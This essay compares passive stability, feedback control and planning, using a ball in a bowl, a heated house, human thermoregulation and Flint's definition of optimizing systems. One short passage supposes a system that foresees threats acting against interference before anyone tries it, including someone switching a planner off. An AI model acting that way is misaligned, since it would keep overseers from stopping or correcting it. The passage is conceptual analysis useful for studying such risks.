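# Passive stability, feedback control and planning: three ways a system reaches an outcome, and which of them can act before a threat arrives

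## Three ways to reach an outcome despite disturbances

A system steers toward an outcome when it tends to reach the same small set of states from many starting points, despite disturbances. A marble in a bowl does this, and so does human blood sugar. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes how the pancreas releases insulin when blood sugar rises and glucagon when it falls, which keeps the concentration near 90 milligrams per 100 millilitres. A household that buys firewood in September for January also steers toward an outcome.

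In passive stability, the system's own physics returns it to the target, without a separate part that senses and corrects deviations. In feedback control, the system measures the difference between its present state and the target and uses it to correct itself. In planning, the system chooses an action by comparing the predicted results of several. Control engineers, biologists and philosophers have studied these methods, as have researchers in cybernetics, a field that took shape in the 1940s around comparing machines with animals.

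### A ball, a thermostat and a planner

A ball released on the inside of a bowl rolls back and forth, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. Its state at any moment is what one needs to know to predict its next movement, in this case its position and velocity. The target set is the set of states that count as the outcome, which for the ball means lying still at or very near the bottom.

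Choosing a target set can take some judgement. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) gives the example of a mouse trying to escape a cat. The mouse may end the encounter in many different states, such as warm or cold, with two ears or one, or in pieces. The target set contains the states that count as a living mouse, and the mouse survives if its state stays within that set.

The basin of attraction is the set of all states from which the system still reaches its target set. A ball at rest just below the rim of a bowl is inside the basin, but a ball at the same spot moving outward fast enough to clear the rim is outside it. Ecologists use the same picture for lakes and forests. In the "stability landscape" of *A Dynamical Systems Framework for Resilience in Ecology* (2015), the horizontal position of a ball stands for the condition of the ecosystem, and the surface may have several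 troughs, each with its own basin. The ball could balance on the high points between troughs but would not stay there after a nudge.

A disturbance is a change from outside that moves the system away from its target or alters how it behaves. Flicking the ball and tilting the bowl are both disturbances. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) calls a perturbation "safe" if it leaves the system at a point within the basin, as most flicks do. A threat is a future disturbance that would push the system out of its basin or remove its means of correction. A hand about to tip the bowl over is a threat, but nothing about the ball changes until the bowl moves.

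A thermostat has a part that senses and acts, which engineers call a controller. In the simplest version, which Åström and Murray call on-off control, the controller subtracts the measured temperature y from the set temperature r to get the error, e = r − y. The heater runs at full power when e is above zero and stops when e is below zero. The temperature therefore swings around the set value, which is acceptable if the swings are small. Suppose the target set is a room temperature between 18 and 22 °C. An unheated room in winter drifts toward the outdoor temperature, so the room returns to 18 °C only because of the heater and its switch. Removing the thermostat therefore removes the basin, whereas the ball has no separate controller to remove, only the bowl itself.

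An example with invented but ordinary numbers shows what a planner adds. Suppose the heater at full power can hold the house 25 degrees above the outdoor temperature, and the house covers about 63 per cent of the way to its final temperature in thirty hours. When a cold front brings −12 °C, the house drifts toward 13 °C even with the heater at full power. If the thermostat was holding it at 18 °C, the house leaves the target set at once and falls to about 16.4 °C after twelve hours. The thermostat is working correctly, but the heater is too weak for this weather.

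The planner has a weather forecast and a model, meaning a part of the system that can be used to predict the effects of different actions. It predicts how several heating schedules would affect the house and picks one that brings the rooms to 22 °C before the front arrives. The house then takes 30 × ln(9/5), or about 17.6 hours, to fall to 18 °C. If the front passes within that time, the house never leaves its target set.

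If it is 5 °C outdoors before the cold arrives, the same heater needs about twelve hours to warm the house from 18 to 22 °C. A planner's horizon is how far ahead it predicts. With a six-hour horizon, it would warm the house only to about 20 °C before the cold arrived.

### Where the gradation comes from

Sorting such behaviour into grades goes back to an essay written during the Second World War. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to an attempt by Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would use tracking data to predict where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as closing a gap between a present and an intended state. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, he and Bigelow applied the same analysis to machines, animals and people.

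*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) considers only an object's inputs and outputs, not its internal organisation. It first divides behaviour by the source of energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy in its output. In passive behaviour, the energy either comes from the immediate input, as when someone throws a stone, or stays outside the object, as when a bird soars. This passive category is broader than passive stability. It includes the soaring bird, which senses the air and corrects its wings, and so uses feedback control in the sense given above even though the wind carries it. The paper subdivides only active behaviour, so it does not classify the ball in the bowl any further.

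Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a final condition, and random if not. A torpedo that homes on its target is purposeful, but a clock is not, because its movement, however orderly, is not directed to a final condition. Rosenblueth and colleagues grant that the definition is vague but keep it because they find the concept useful.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "feedback" in its narrow sense, where the margin of error between an object and its goal controls what the object does. A snake that strikes at a frog is purposeful but has no feedback during the strike, which is over before a signal could travel from the eye to the brain and on to the muscles. The paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, which is awkward for the snake example. The explanation seems to be that the snake needs a signal from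 the frog at some time, but not after the strike has started.

Feedback behaviour is either predictive or non-predictive. An amoeba merely follows the source to which it reacts, and there is no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving one. A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either, because smell carries only spatial information and prediction also requires a time axis. A cat chasing a mouse heads for where the mouse is going to be, which is first-order prediction because the cat has one path to foresee. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower must foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of higher order still. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it likely that the nervous system of a rat or a dog does not permit third- or fourth-order prediction, though they cite no experiment for this.

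The 1943 scheme is a weak guide to which systems can foresee a threat, partly because it treats prediction as a kind of feedback behaviour. That fits a cat chasing a mouse, because the cat keeps watching the mouse and correcting its run. But a heater that switched on whenever frost was forecast, with no thermometer in the room, would act on a prediction without feedback, and the scheme has no category for it. Control engineers call this feedforward, which Åström and Murray describe as measuring a disturbance before it enters the system and counteracting it before it has an effect. They recommend combining feedforward with feedback, because feedforward needs a good model of the process, and without one the correction may be the wrong size or come at the wrong time.

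The orders of prediction are also a poor measure of foresight about danger. They count the paths that the behaving object must foresee, but do not show how far ahead it predicts or whether it compares courses of action. In all of the examples, the thing predicted is prey or a target. A cat could be excellent at intercepting mice yet unable to anticipate a dog.

Rosenblueth and colleagues claimed little more for the scheme than this. They write that each dichotomy "singles out arbitrarily one feature" and leaves a shapeless remainder, that the divisions use different kinds of criteria, and that behaviour could equally be sorted into linear and non-linear, or continuous and discontinuous. They wanted to make predictive behaviour stand out as a class so that others could devise harder and harder tests for it.

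### Acting in advance and keeping a reserve

A system acts in advance when it responds to information about a disturbance before that disturbance has changed the thing being controlled. In Ashby's example, a mouse approached by a cat may reach its hole before the claws strike, reacting to the threat rather than to the disaster. Ashby contrasts this with a water-bath controlled by a thermostat. If someone walks toward the bath with a cold flask to immerse, the thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water begins to cool.

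The body has regulators like the water-bath. People who live at high altitude develop more red blood cells, but a prolonged shortage of oxygen triggers the increase, so it does not begin when they decide to move to the mountains.

Some feedback controllers make predictions, which makes them harder to distinguish from planning. Åström and Murray describe a common type that uses the rate at which the error is changing to estimate what the error will be a short time later. Such a controller begins to correct sooner than a plain thermostat would, but it does not act in advance, because it has nothing to extrapolate until the disturbance has started to change the temperature.

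A standing reserve is a margin that a system keeps at all times, and it protects without any information about what is coming. Ashby's example is the tortoise's shell, which reduces blows and bites to almost nothing by the time they reach the soft tissue. He contrasts it with a fencer without armour, who must watch his opponent, learn what thrust is coming and have the parry ready. Ashby treats the two as extreme forms of one function, since both keep disturbances away from the variables on which life depends. They are opposites in their need for foresight, because the shell protects the tortoise equally well when it is asleep.

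In the heated house, a reserve can easily look like foresight. Suppose the owner has no forecast and keeps the thermostat at 22 °C all winter. When the front arrives, this house also stays above 18 °C for 17.6 hours, so that night's temperature record alone would not distinguish it from the planner's house. The two houses differ in their fuel bills for the rest of the winter, and only the planner's house would lose its protection without the weather forecast.

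### The question, and an order for judging a system

The planner can foresee a threat and act before it arrives, while the ball cannot. It is less clear at which grade between them this first becomes possible. A plain thermostat has no information about the cold front, but a mouse that runs at the sight of a cat acts in advance. It may do so through a fixed link between seeing the cat and running, without comparing possible futures.

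Someone can stop a system that only recovers from interference by pushing harder than it can correct for, or by disabling the part that makes corrections. If the system also acts to prevent interference, it may act against a push before anyone tries it, so a push that works today is weaker evidence that the same push will work tomorrow.

An analyst first describes the system's boundary, its target states and the disturbances it meets. To tell passive stability from feedback control, the analyst looks for a part that senses and corrects, and asks whether the system would still return to the target without it. If there is such a part, the analyst finds how large and how sudden a disturbance it can correct. Disturbances beyond those limits are the ones worth foreseeing, so this step comes before the search for action in advance. In that search, the analyst looks for a response that begins before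 the controlled variable has changed and stops when the early information stops.

Testing for planning makes sense only after this, because a fixed reaction to a warning sign can look much like foresight. Good performance alone does not show that a system plans, and theorists still disagree about whether every successful regulator must contain a model.

Threats to the controller itself come last because they demand the most from any model the system has. The planner in the heated house may predict the weather three days ahead but not represent a blown fuse or a person walking over to switch the planner off.

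## Describing the system before judging it

An analyst makes four choices before assigning a grade: where the system's boundary lies, which states form the target set, which disturbances to consider, and how long to watch. Changing one of them can change the verdict on the same physical object. A heated house illustrates this and is simple enough to calculate by hand.

### A house with one equation

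Let T be the indoor temperature and To the outdoor temperature, both in °C, with time in hours. The indoor temperature changes at the rate

dT/dt = (To − T)/10 + h

The term (To − T)/10 is the exchange of heat through the walls. A house at 20 °C loses 1 °C per hour when it is 10 °C outdoors, and the loss slows as the two temperatures approach each other. The term h is the rate at which the heater would warm the house if it lost no heat, and it can range from 0 to 2.5 °C per hour. The target set is 18 to 22 °C. The thermostat's set point, the temperature at which it measures no error, is 20 °C. The outdoor temperature is normally 10 °C, so holding 20 °C takes h = 1. This house leaks heat three times as fast as the one in the earlier cold-front example.

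Suppose the heater fails when the house is at 20 °C. The indoor temperature then follows T = 10 + 10e^(−t/10), falling to 18 °C after about 2.2 hours and to 10.9 °C after a day. The house stays in its target set for the first two hours without heating, so an analyst who looked only at those hours could wrongly conclude that it needs no controller.

The description also depends on which target set the analyst chooses. If the target is "within 1 °C of the outdoor temperature", an unheated house is passively stable, because it reaches the target from any starting point and returns to it after any brief warming or cooling. If the target is 18 to 22 °C, nothing in the same house steers its temperature toward that range.

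Moving the boundary changes what counts as a disturbance. If the system includes only the rooms, the heater and the thermostat, a blown fuse disables it. If it also includes a resident who keeps spare fuses, it recovers within minutes.

The grade can depend on which disturbances are listed, because a system may be passively stable against one and not another. Suppose the heater jams at h = 1, so that the thermostat no longer affects it. With 10 °C outdoors the equation becomes dT/dt = (20 − T)/10, and the house still drifts to 20 °C from any temperature. If an open door cools the rooms to 16 °C, they return to 18 °C about seven hours after someone shuts it, compared with just over an hour under a working on-off thermostat. Both houses recover, but the jammed one does so by passive stability, because its heating no longer depends on any measurement of the temperature. If the outdoor temperature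 falls to 0 °C, the jammed house cools toward 10 °C, while the thermostat keeps the other near 20 °C by running the heater about 80 per cent of the time.

Anyone who accepts the four choices can check the verdicts, so they aren't arbitrary, but a verdict given without those choices is incomplete. In one theorem about internal models, even regulation is relative to an observer.

### Flint's definition of an optimizing system

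*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) proposes a definition that makes most of these choices explicit. An optimizing system tends to evolve toward a set of target configurations from any point in a larger basin of attraction, and it continues to do so despite perturbations. A configuration is the physical arrangement of the whole system. The system includes both the thing that changes and whatever is changing it, so there is no separate optimizer outside it.

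One of his examples is a team of builders sealed in a chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day and still end up with the house in the blueprint. Another is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it still converges on the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such interference.

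Flint describes such systems by three measures:

- **Robustness** is the number of dimensions along which one can perturb the system without changing its tendency, and the size of the perturbation it can absorb along each. A self-driving car may cope with being somewhere else on the road but not with changes to critical bits in its computer's memory.
- **Duality** is the extent to which one can separate the part doing the work from the part it works on. A robot that moves a vase is highly dual. It can handle many changes to the vase and the room, but many small faults in the robot would stop it.
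- **Retargetability** is whether a microscopic change could give the system a different target and leave it otherwise intact. Changing a few memory registers would make the robot take the vase elsewhere. No comparable change would send a ball to a different part of a valley. A tree lies between them, because giving it leaves of another shape would mean editing the genes in all of its cells.

Flint classifies a ball in a valley as an optimizing system because it reaches the bottom even if someone moves it or changes its speed on the way down, though not if someone turns it into a cube. He does not classify a satellite in orbit as one, because after a nudge it follows a new orbit and does not tend to return to the old one. Later in the essay, he gives a satellite as an example of a limit cycle, a loop toward which nearby paths converge. This conflicts with his earlier classification, which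 is better because the nudged satellite's path does not converge on anything.

The bottle cap example comes from Daniel Filan, who objected that some definitions would absurdly count a bottle cap as an optimizer because it keeps water in a bottle. Flint replies that in this case the basin and the target set are both the set of all arrangements with the water inside. The water just stays where it is, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

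A tree qualifies as an optimizing system because it grows toward its full size from a seed, a sapling or even a stump. But it has no separate engine of optimization. Flint considers DNA as a candidate and rejects it, because DNA does nothing without the cell's machinery and the rest of the tree. He treats the question of whether a person's liver is an optimizer the same way, comparing it to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

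The description includes a time span because any sealed system eventually runs out of energy. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or adding a time T, so that a system counts if it tends toward its target until T. He does not consider the problem serious. But for the house whose heater has failed, whether the system counts depends on the choice of T.

### Objections to the definition

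In the comments under the essay, one reader tested the definition on a metal bar with uneven temperature. The temperature evens out from almost any starting distribution that does not vaporize the metal, so the bar seems to qualify, and so might any closed system moving toward higher entropy. The reader added that the bar looks more robust than an AI agent, because it would still conduct heat without a sliver of its metal, while removing a tiny piece of the agent's computer could disable the agent.

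Flint accepted a similar case, a black hole that pulls in a galaxy. He compared it to a ball rolling downhill and conceded that his definition was not yet a good definition of agency. The metal bar is an awkward example for anyone who wants "optimizing" to mean something impressive, but it is easy to classify by its means, as passively stable.

One commenter passed on a more serious critique from a colleague. The essay words its definition in three ways that are close but not equivalent. Only one of them states that the target set must be smaller than the basin, and none gives a rule for choosing the size of either. The colleague imagined a bottle cap that lets water molecules in but not out. In a sealed room, every water molecule would eventually end up in the bottle. If the analyst defines the basin as "all the water inside", as Flint did, this bottle is not an optimizing system. If the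 basin includes the molecules in the room, it is one, although nothing physical has changed. The proposed remedy is to require a basin larger than the target set and then judge the system by its behaviour. That works for both the one-way cap and an ordinary cap, because an ordinary cap never draws the outside water in.

How we classify a satellite also depends on the boundary and target we choose. Drag slowly brings it down, so if the target set is "a pile of wreckage on the ground", it behaves like the ball in the valley. If the boundary includes thrusters that hold the orbit, and the target is that orbit, drag becomes the disturbance.

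Another commenter argued that "despite perturbations" adds nothing, because a push that leaves a system inside its basin cannot stop it from reaching the target. This is true of pushes that change only the system's state, such as a flick of the ball. It is not true of changes to how the system moves, such as a new wall across the valley, unless the analyst has already included the wall among the possible configurations. Much of the difference between a ball and a robot is in how they respond to such changes.

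### Whether ball and robot lie on one gradient

Flint adds to the valley a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom. Someone then builds a barrier halfway down. The ball alone would stop there, but a capable robot lifts it over. Since the system with the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance, Flint calls it more robust. He says that a sequence of systems lies between the two, and concludes that there is "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness" and no sharp line between systems that optimize and systems that do not.

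He also notes that the robot adds new ways for microscopic changes to break the system. Cutting a wire or flipping one critical bit could leave the robot inert, and reversing a sign in its code could make it carry the ball to the highest point. This weakens the gradient, because adding the robot makes the system more robust to barriers but less robust to tiny faults. Which system ranks higher depends on which disturbances the analyst lists and how much weight each one gets. Another commenter showed that an analyst can make a system look as robust as desired by adding dummy dimensions to its description, all of which return to zero at every step.

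Even with an agreed list of disturbances, you cannot tell how a system withstands them from the number it withstands. For example, the list might contain only sudden changes of indoor temperature, to anything between 10 and 30 °C, with 10 °C outdoors and a span of one day. In the worst case, the house with the jammed heater returns to its target set within about 16 hours, and the house with the working thermostat within about five. Both recover from everything on the list, so they have the same basin and the same robustness, yet the first is passively stable and the second uses feedback control. Adding cold weather to the list breaks the tie, but ties also occur at higher grades, as with the planner's house and the one kept at 22 °C all winter.

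Robustness also varies widely within a grade. The same thermostat wired to a heater half as strong can keep a room warm only in much milder cold, but it is still feedback control.

Duality does not distinguish feedback control from planning, since a thermostat and a planning robot are both highly dual. A separate engine suggests a controller, but a system with low duality is not necessarily passive like the ball. A tree has low duality, yet as one commenter observed, it grows leaves toward light and roots toward water, and sheds its leaves with the seasons.

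Flint asked whether and how strongly a system optimizes, and deliberately set aside whether it has intentions, so a gradient is reasonable for his purpose. One reader preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning toward a goal, and admitted that this first attempt would leave out evolution. This definition would separate the planner from the thermostat. But applying it requires looking inside the system or finding tests that reveal its inner workings from outside, and even telling a spring from a controller takes such a test.

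*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* presents a related puzzle. A decent Go player is trying to win while, unknown to him, a famous master stands behind him, ready to take over if he collapses or starts to play badly. His side is very likely to win whatever happens to him. If we draw the system's boundary around both people, the win is extremely robust, but we can learn almost nothing from that robustness about how the player chooses his moves, or whether he looks ahead at all.

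### Body temperature as a worked case

The jammed house had one grade for open doors and failed against the weather, so a grade applies to an outcome paired with a disturbance. Human body temperature shows how many grades a single body can have. The disturbance here is cold, and the outcome is a core temperature, in the brain and internal organs, of 36.5 to 37.5 °C, the resting range given in *Functional links between thermoregulation and sleep in children*.

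During a short exposure to cold, the heat already stored in the body protects it considerably. *An advanced computational bioheat transfer model for a human body* compares two simulated bodies, one with working controls and one without shivering, sweating or changes in skin blood flow. After 33 minutes in the cold, the core temperature was about the same in both, while tissue toward the surface was up to 1 °C cooler in the body without controls. Heat capacity is a standing reserve, but it is not strictly passive stability because it slows the fall in temperature without reversing it. The exposure was mild, and the simulated core never became cold enough to trigger shivering, so a longer or harsher test could have come out differently.

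The body also limits the heat it loses through the skin. *Supraclavicular Skin Temperature as a Measure of 18F-FDG Uptake by BAT* reports that cooling lowered the mean skin temperature of 24 healthy young men from 33.3 to 28.7 °C, while their mean core temperature remained at 36.7 °C. The skin farthest from the trunk cooled most, by almost 6 degrees, which the paper interprets as an insulating response.

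Shivering is feedback control when a fall in core temperature sets it off. But Ramsay and Woods (2014), in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation*, describe how sensors in the skin respond to a cold place before the core temperature has changed. Their signals can raise heat production or narrow the blood vessels in the skin. This response acts in advance if the outcome is core temperature, but it reacts to a change that has already happened if the outcome is skin temperature. Either way, the body does not need to compare possible futures, since a fixed link from skin to muscle or blood vessel would be enough.

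Putting on a coat before going out can be planning. *A theory of social thermoregulation in human primates* describes coats and heating systems as predictive control of temperature, and as probably the most efficient way for humans to regulate it. The paper links them to brain mechanisms for working memory and executive control, which differ from those behind more immediate adjustments. By contrast, *The Role of the Skin in Interoception* describes people changing clothes in response to cold they already feel. Wearing a coat is therefore not enough to determine the grade. A man who buttons his coat at the bus stop because he is cold is correcting an error. If he takes the coat every morning from November to March out of habit, he is showing a cue-triggered response, a fixed or learned link from an early sign to a protective action. He is planning if he reads the forecast, compares how the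 walk would go with and without the coat, and chooses accordingly.

Calling the human body a planner would be too coarse. A man who puts on a coat before a cold walk is planning, but in the first moments after falling through ice he has only his stored heat and his reflexes. In summer the coat would make him hotter, so he relies on sweating or shade. The most advanced response a system shows to any threat is therefore poor evidence of how it will respond to a particular one.

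The target set needs the same care, because bodies change it. A core temperature of 39 °C in a hot room is a deviation, and the body works to lose heat. During an infection, the body may shiver to reach that same 39 °C. Ramsay and Woods report a rule from the physiologist Christopher Gordon, who calls a change "forced" if the body's responses oppose it and "regulated" if they help it along. Bechtel and Bich (2024) explain in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* that earlier physiologists saw hibernation as a failure to maintain the internal environment, until Nicholas Mrosovsky showed that hibernating mammals still regulate their temperature around a lower value.

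### Homeostasis, allostasis and prediction

Physiologists disagree about how much the term "homeostasis" covers. Walter Cannon coined it in the 1920s for the steady conditions that the body maintains and the processes that maintain them. He chose the prefix "homeo-" because it means similar, not identical, and he gave a range for normal body temperature, 36.3 to 37.3 °C. Textbooks often present homeostasis more narrowly, as negative feedback toward a fixed set point. Bechtel and Bich trace this version to the cyberneticists and to physiologists who adopted their approach, such as Harold Hammel. In 1965 Hammel wrote the body's response to cold as R − R0 = α(Th − Tset), where R is the metabolic rate, R0 its basal value, Th the measured temperature, Tset the set point and α a constant.

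Even the existence of a set point is in doubt. Andrej Romanovsky argues that the brain region Hammel favoured does not compare temperature with a reference, and that several independent loops together produce a "balance point". Ramsay and Woods keep the term "set point" as a metaphor, meaning that the body behaves as if it had one. Similarly, the jammed house settles at 20 °C although its thermostat's set point no longer affects the heating.

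In 1986 Martin Moore-Ede divided homeostasis into a reactive form, which corrects a change that has happened, and a predictive form, which prepares for a challenge at a predictable time. He pointed out that some responses, such as making particular proteins, are too slow if they start only when the need arises. Two years later Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed "allostasis", or stability through change. In their account, the most efficient regulation anticipates needs from past experience, the level the body defends shifts with circumstances, and the brain coordinates the responses. Sterling has since argued that allostasis should replace homeostasis.

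Several physiologists disagree with this. Roger Carpenter held that allostasis adds nothing that homeostasis didn't already cover, and Michel Cabanac held that it blurs the understanding of regulation. By contrast, Kent Berridge excludes anticipatory responses from homeostasis because no deviation triggers them. Ramsay and Woods think homeostasis can accommodate anticipation, and Bechtel and Bich reach a similar conclusion from Cannon's original, broader idea. The debate continues. *Bridging physiology and psychology*, a 2026 paper on teaching, presents the move from reactive homeostasis to predictive allostasis as a major advance, while Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, say that allostasis expands the older concept without modifying it.

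Much of this dispute is about terminology. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement*, which builds on Sterling's critique, acknowledges little disagreement that the brain produces anticipatory behaviour. The more important difficulty for judging a system is that "allostasis" groups together processes that can occur separately. Fever shifts the temperature the body defends in response to an infection that has already arrived. A daily body clock prepares for morning by timing alone, without comparing alternative actions. Knowing that a response is allostatic is therefore not enough to tell whether it involves planning.

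It can be hard to tell from a record alone whether a system is correcting a deviation or preparing for one. Blood sugar, for example, often dips shortly before a meal. Ramsay and Woods note that the dip can be read as a deviation that causes eating, which would make the meal a feedback correction. It can also be read as preparation, since the body releases insulin before an expected meal and so reduces the rise in blood sugar that follows. Because the curve is the same in both cases, telling them apart takes an intervention, such as giving the usual signs of a meal at an unusual hour, when blood sugar is steady, and seeing whether it still dips.

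## Telling passive stability from feedback control

A record of movement, like a blood-sugar curve, may not show whether a system uses feedback. Two systems may return to their targets along identical paths even though only one of them measures anything. Knowing what makes a ball settle helps explain how this can happen.

### A quantity that only falls

In the 1890s the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov showed how to prove, without calculating a system's path, that the system returns to its target. The method is to find a quantity, now called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the target, positive at every other nearby state, and falls as the system moves. If such a quantity exists, the system can't drift away, because that would make the quantity rise.

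For a ball in a bowl, the quantity is energy. Let V be the energy of a solid ball of mass m, rolling at speed v, with its centre a height z above its resting position:

V = (7/10)mv² + mgz

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². The 7/10 is the sum of 1/2 for the ball's travel and 1/5 for its spin. Friction turns some of V into heat and nothing replaces it, so V falls until the ball lies still at the bottom.

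The same formula gives the hardest knock the ball can receive without leaving the bowl. Suppose the ball's centre must climb 5 cm to clear the rim. A ball at the bottom can escape only if (7/10)v² exceeds g × 0.05, which requires a speed above about 0.84 m/s in any direction. Friction makes the true limit slightly higher. A puck sliding without friction would need 0.99 m/s, because it carries no energy in spin. A ball that has already climbed half that height needs only 0.59 m/s.

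If someone is about to flick the ball at 1 m/s, neither the ball nor the bowl can respond to the threat by raising the rim. A bowl 10 cm deep would hold the ball at any speed up to 1.18 m/s, but the extra depth would be there whether or not a threat was coming.

A Lyapunov function can be a quantity other than energy. In the house whose heater has jammed at h = 1, the square of the difference between the indoor temperature and 20 °C is a Lyapunov function. This square halves about every three and a half hours as long as the outdoor temperature stays at 10 °C.

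### Two masses, one equation

A mass on a damped spring obeys

m x″ = −k x − c x′

where x is its distance from the target, x′ its speed, x″ its acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and c the strength of the damping. Now take away the spring and the damper. In their place, put a sensor that measures x, a circuit that works out x′, and a motor that pushes with a force of −kx − cx′. Engineers call this a proportional-derivative controller, because one part of the force is proportional to the error and the other to the error's rate of change. The mass obeys the same equation as before.

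Suppose the mass is 1 kg, k is 25 newtons per metre and c is 6 newton-seconds per metre. If either mass is released 10 cm from the target, it crosses the target after 0.55 seconds, overshoots by just under 1 cm, and settles. Under a steady force of 1 newton, either mass comes to rest 4 cm from the target. Because the two respond identically, watching them move would not show which one has the motor.

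Lyapunov's method can't distinguish them either. For both masses, the quantity ½mx′² + ½kx² falls at the rate cx′², which is zero only at the instants when the mass reverses direction. The term ½kx² is real energy stored in the stretched metal of the spring, but with the motor no such energy is stored and the term is only a quantity used in the proof.

Unlike a spring, a real motor acts after a slight delay. Many controllers also remove the 4 cm offset by adding up past errors, which a plain spring can't do. But a designer can leave out that sum and make the delay very small, and robot designers often program motors to imitate springs.

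Growing swings are a better clue to feedback control. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues described a machine that chases a moving light, overshoots, turns back harder and overshoots further until it misses. They compared it to a patient with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement, whose hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. A damped spring can't do this after a single knock, because its energy only falls. Growing swings therefore show that something is feeding in energy, but not that anything is measuring, since a steady wind can set a flag flapping without any measurement.

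### Proposed dividing lines

Philosophers of biology came to the same problem by asking what goal-directed things have in common. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea adopt two marks of goal-directedness from the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance, and plasticity is the tendency to find that course from different starting points. Both masses show persistence and plasticity, and so does a rock falling down a well, which Babcock and McShea accept as minimally goal-directed.

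They then ask where the guidance comes from. A swimmer caught in a rip current is carried out to sea by an outside influence, while one who swims out to get away from noisy children is guided by states of her own brain, and only she is acting as an agent. This distinction is sensible for swimmers, but for the two masses it depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. The spring and the motor are both outside a boundary around the mass alone, and both inside one around the whole apparatus.

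The 1943 scheme distinguished active from passive behaviour by the source of energy, and that does separate the pair. Pulling the sprung mass 10 cm aside stores an eighth of a joule in the spring, and the same energy brings the mass back, whereas the motor draws on a battery. But the distinction fails for other systems. The jammed heater burns fuel continuously while measuring nothing, and a toilet cistern's float valve shuts off the water at the right level with no power supply of its own. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, looking back on the early days of cybernetics, describes energy as "immaterial" to the problem, which was about signals in closed paths.

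The early critics did not settle what counts as a signal. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, paraphrased negative feedback as behaviour whose effects act indirectly back on the object and oppose what it is doing. A mass on a spring comes close to meeting this description, because moving the mass stretches the spring, which then opposes the movement. Only the word "indirectly" could exclude it. Taylor also pointed out that the 1943 definition of behaviour, as any change relative to the surroundings, would cover a motionless object with other things moving around it.

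Twenty years later, Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that Taylor and other critics had mostly attacked the paper's black-box approach and its use of the word "teleological", while both sides had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. The example of the two masses supports both complaints. A method restricted to inputs and outputs can't distinguish the masses when their inputs and outputs match, and intuition doesn't settle whether a spring counts as feedback.

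Nagel's own attempt, from the 1970s, is more useful. His problem case was the pendulum, which returns to rest after a gust of wind but hardly seems to be pursuing a goal. He required the correcting variable and the variable it corrects to be independent, meaning that, within limits, either could have any value at a given moment whatever the value of the other. The regulation of blood water qualifies because the kidneys could in principle excrete a lot or a little water at any given level of water in the blood. The pendulum does not qualify because gravity and the length of the string fix the restoring force at each displacement.

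The independence criterion classifies the two masses correctly. The spring's pull depends on its stretch, and nobody can change one without changing the other. The motor could push with any force at any position, and only the circuit makes it push with the right one. However, nobody can see this independence while the circuit is working, because the motor's force then follows position as closely as the spring's does. Independence concerns what would happen if someone interfered with the system. It is also not sufficient for feedback control, since the jammed heater's output is independent of the room's temperature but corrects nothing.

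### A separate part, and a target that is easy to change

*Biological regulation* (Bich, Mossio and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes regulation from dynamic stability by looking for a separate subsystem. In dynamic stability, a whole network absorbs a disturbance through the links that already keep it running. Regulation needs a dedicated part that works at its own rate and meets five requirements. The organism must make the part itself, and the part must be decoupled from the processes it regulates. Particular changes in conditions must trigger it, not changes in the amount of its own ingredients. It must shift the organism from one way of running to another, and the new way must cope with the new conditions.

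Their clearest case is a swimming bacterium. When receptors on the cell detect a change in nearby chemicals, a protein called CheY takes on a phosphate group, leaves the receptor and attaches to the motor that turns the flagella, the cell's propellers. The motor reverses, and the cell tumbles and sets off in a new direction. This response depends on whether CheY carries the phosphate, not on how much CheY there is. The cell's metabolism builds and powers this machinery but does not determine when it acts.

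The spring fails these requirements because it has no mechanism separate from its stretch. The sensor and motor meet the decoupling requirement, and position triggers them. But they do not produce themselves or switch the mass between regimes. A household thermostat would fail for the same reasons. Bich and colleagues wrote the list for living cells, and only the decoupling and triggering requirements are much help for machines.

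In many chains of reactions in cells, the final product binds to an enzyme near the start of the chain and slows it down, so that the cell does not make too much. Textbooks call this feedback inhibition, but Bich and colleagues class it as a borderline case of dynamic stability, because a single enzyme both controls the reaction and responds, so the loop can't be split into a controller and a controlled part. That seems too strict. The product binds away from the site where the enzyme does its chemistry, so a mutation could disable the inhibition and leave the enzyme working. If feedback control means correction driven by a measured difference, this enzyme does it, even though the same molecule also carries out the reaction.

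Another candidate test is how easily one can change the target, which Flint calls retargetability. Changing a number sends the motor-driven mass to a point 5 cm further along, but moving the spring's anchor by 5 cm shifts the sprung mass just as reliably. Moving the anchor while the mass is still at its old position takes about 0.03 joules of energy, or about 3 joules with a spring a hundred times stiffer. Changing the number takes almost no energy, however strong the motor is. A small signal that controls a large force is therefore better evidence of a controller than an adjustable target is.

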